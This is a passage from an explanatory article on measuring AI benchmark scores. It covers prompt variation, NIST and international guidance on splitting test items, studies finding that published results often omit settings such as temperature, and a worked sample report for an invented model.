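Replacing ten repeats of one prompt with single runs of ten prompts nearly halves the error without adding runs. Using more than ten prompts by dropping questions increases the error. With about four or more prompts, the choice of questions contributes more to the error than the choice of prompts. If the standard deviation between prompts were only 1 point, the error would fall less, from 2.7 points with one prompt to 2.3 with ten. Five to ten prompts therefore seem a sensible start for estimating an average score on a benchmark of a few hundred questions. Estimating a low percentile requires many more.

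### What official guidance asks for

NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) discusses how sensitive scores are to prompts and warns that the usual statistics may leave out variation from prompt format. It also covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft in January 2026, and the international network of AI institutes still cited the draft version in July.

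The July document, the network's *Best Practice* guide, has more detailed advice on prompts. Evaluators should divide the test items into three sets that don't overlap:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Reading answers and trying things out by hand |
| Tuning | 70–80% of the items | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of the items | The final score only |

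It refers evaluators to the UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol for details of the split. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and why they chose the final configuration. The record should include the model version, provider, sampling settings, reasoning effort, prompt templates, marking rule, safeguards and full logs.

The network says that scoring should be identical when models are compared, but it allows prompts to differ if the aim is to measure what each model can do. This agrees with the evidence that a prompt tuned for one model often works less well for another.

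The suggested percentages work badly for small benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a 25% evaluation set has about 50, and a score of 80% on it has a standard error of 5.7 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. An evaluator comparing only a few prompts can reasonably reverse the proportions and keep most of the items for the final score.

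The document also does not address how many prompts to test. It treats prompts mainly as something to improve, which helps evaluators find the best score but does little to help them measure typical performance. It does not set priorities for evaluators with small budgets either, which the network acknowledges is an open question.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers criticize the draft for concentrating on accuracy. They call for running each task several times, testing reworded instructions, and reporting how results vary. The draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, while the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They had tested 14 models as agents in over 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 but reliability hardly improved.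 The agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts, yet failed when someone reworded an instruction.

The Princeton group is promoting its own twelve reliability measures and calls its findings preliminary, but its main point doesn't depend on either. An agent that fails the same 30% of tasks every time needs a different fix from one that fails a random 30% each time, and you can't tell them apart from a single run.

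*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that reports include at least the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits and uncertainty of the result.

### What published results leave out

Most scores are published without even the basic settings used to produce them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each came with the temperature and the token limit, plus three more details for agents. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Temperature was missing for 93.9% and the token limit for 95.6%.

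Developers reported none of the basic settings for 180 pairs of model and benchmark, while outside evaluators who tested the same pairs reported 16.6% of them on average.

"Missing" here means missing from the collected records, which come largely from leaderboards and evaluation software. A setting that a developer mentions only in the appendix of a long report could count as missing, so the figures may overstate how often developers fail to disclose settings, though a reader comparing scores on a leaderboard wouldn't see that setting either. The figures may also understate the gap, because the check for ordinary benchmarks didn't require the prompt. A result could pass with its temperature and token limit but no prompt.

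Unreported settings matter most when scores disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences will be sampling error, which the threshold doesn't account for, but nobody can tell which ones without knowing the settings.

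### A result written out

A short report can include what a reader needs. The one below is for an invented model and test, with numbers based on the 2,000-answer example. It reserves most of the questions for the final score and reports typical performance separately from the result of a prompt search.

> This test estimates how well Model X answers first-year chemistry questions when people word their instructions clearly, not the most the model can do. The evaluators tested version X-2026-10-01 through the developer's own service on November 3–5, 2026, using temperature 1, top-p 1, medium reasoning effort and a limit of 8,000 tokens, with no tools and the usual safeguards on. A program marked the final answers and accepted equivalent forms. Two chemists agreed with its marking on 98 of 100 answers. Of the 280 questions, 5 served for exploration, 75 for tuning and 200 for the final scores.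 The evaluators drew ten prompts at random, without looking at scores, from 60 rewordings that two people had checked for meaning. They ran each prompt once on all 200 final questions. The average score was 60%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 65% that allows for other prompts from the same pool and other questions of the same kind. Individual prompts scored between 53% and 67%. With five of the prompts chosen at random, the model answered 28% of the questions correctly with all five and 88% with at least one. These two figures reflect run-to-run variation as well as the choice of prompt. Eleven of the 2,000 answers hit the token limit and counted as wrong. In a separate search, the evaluators tried 12 other prompts on the tuning questions. The best scored 71% there and 64% on the final questions, so with 95% confidence the model can score at least 58% on questions like these with that prompt.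 The appendix contains every prompt, including the 11 discarded ones, along with the marking program and all the answers.
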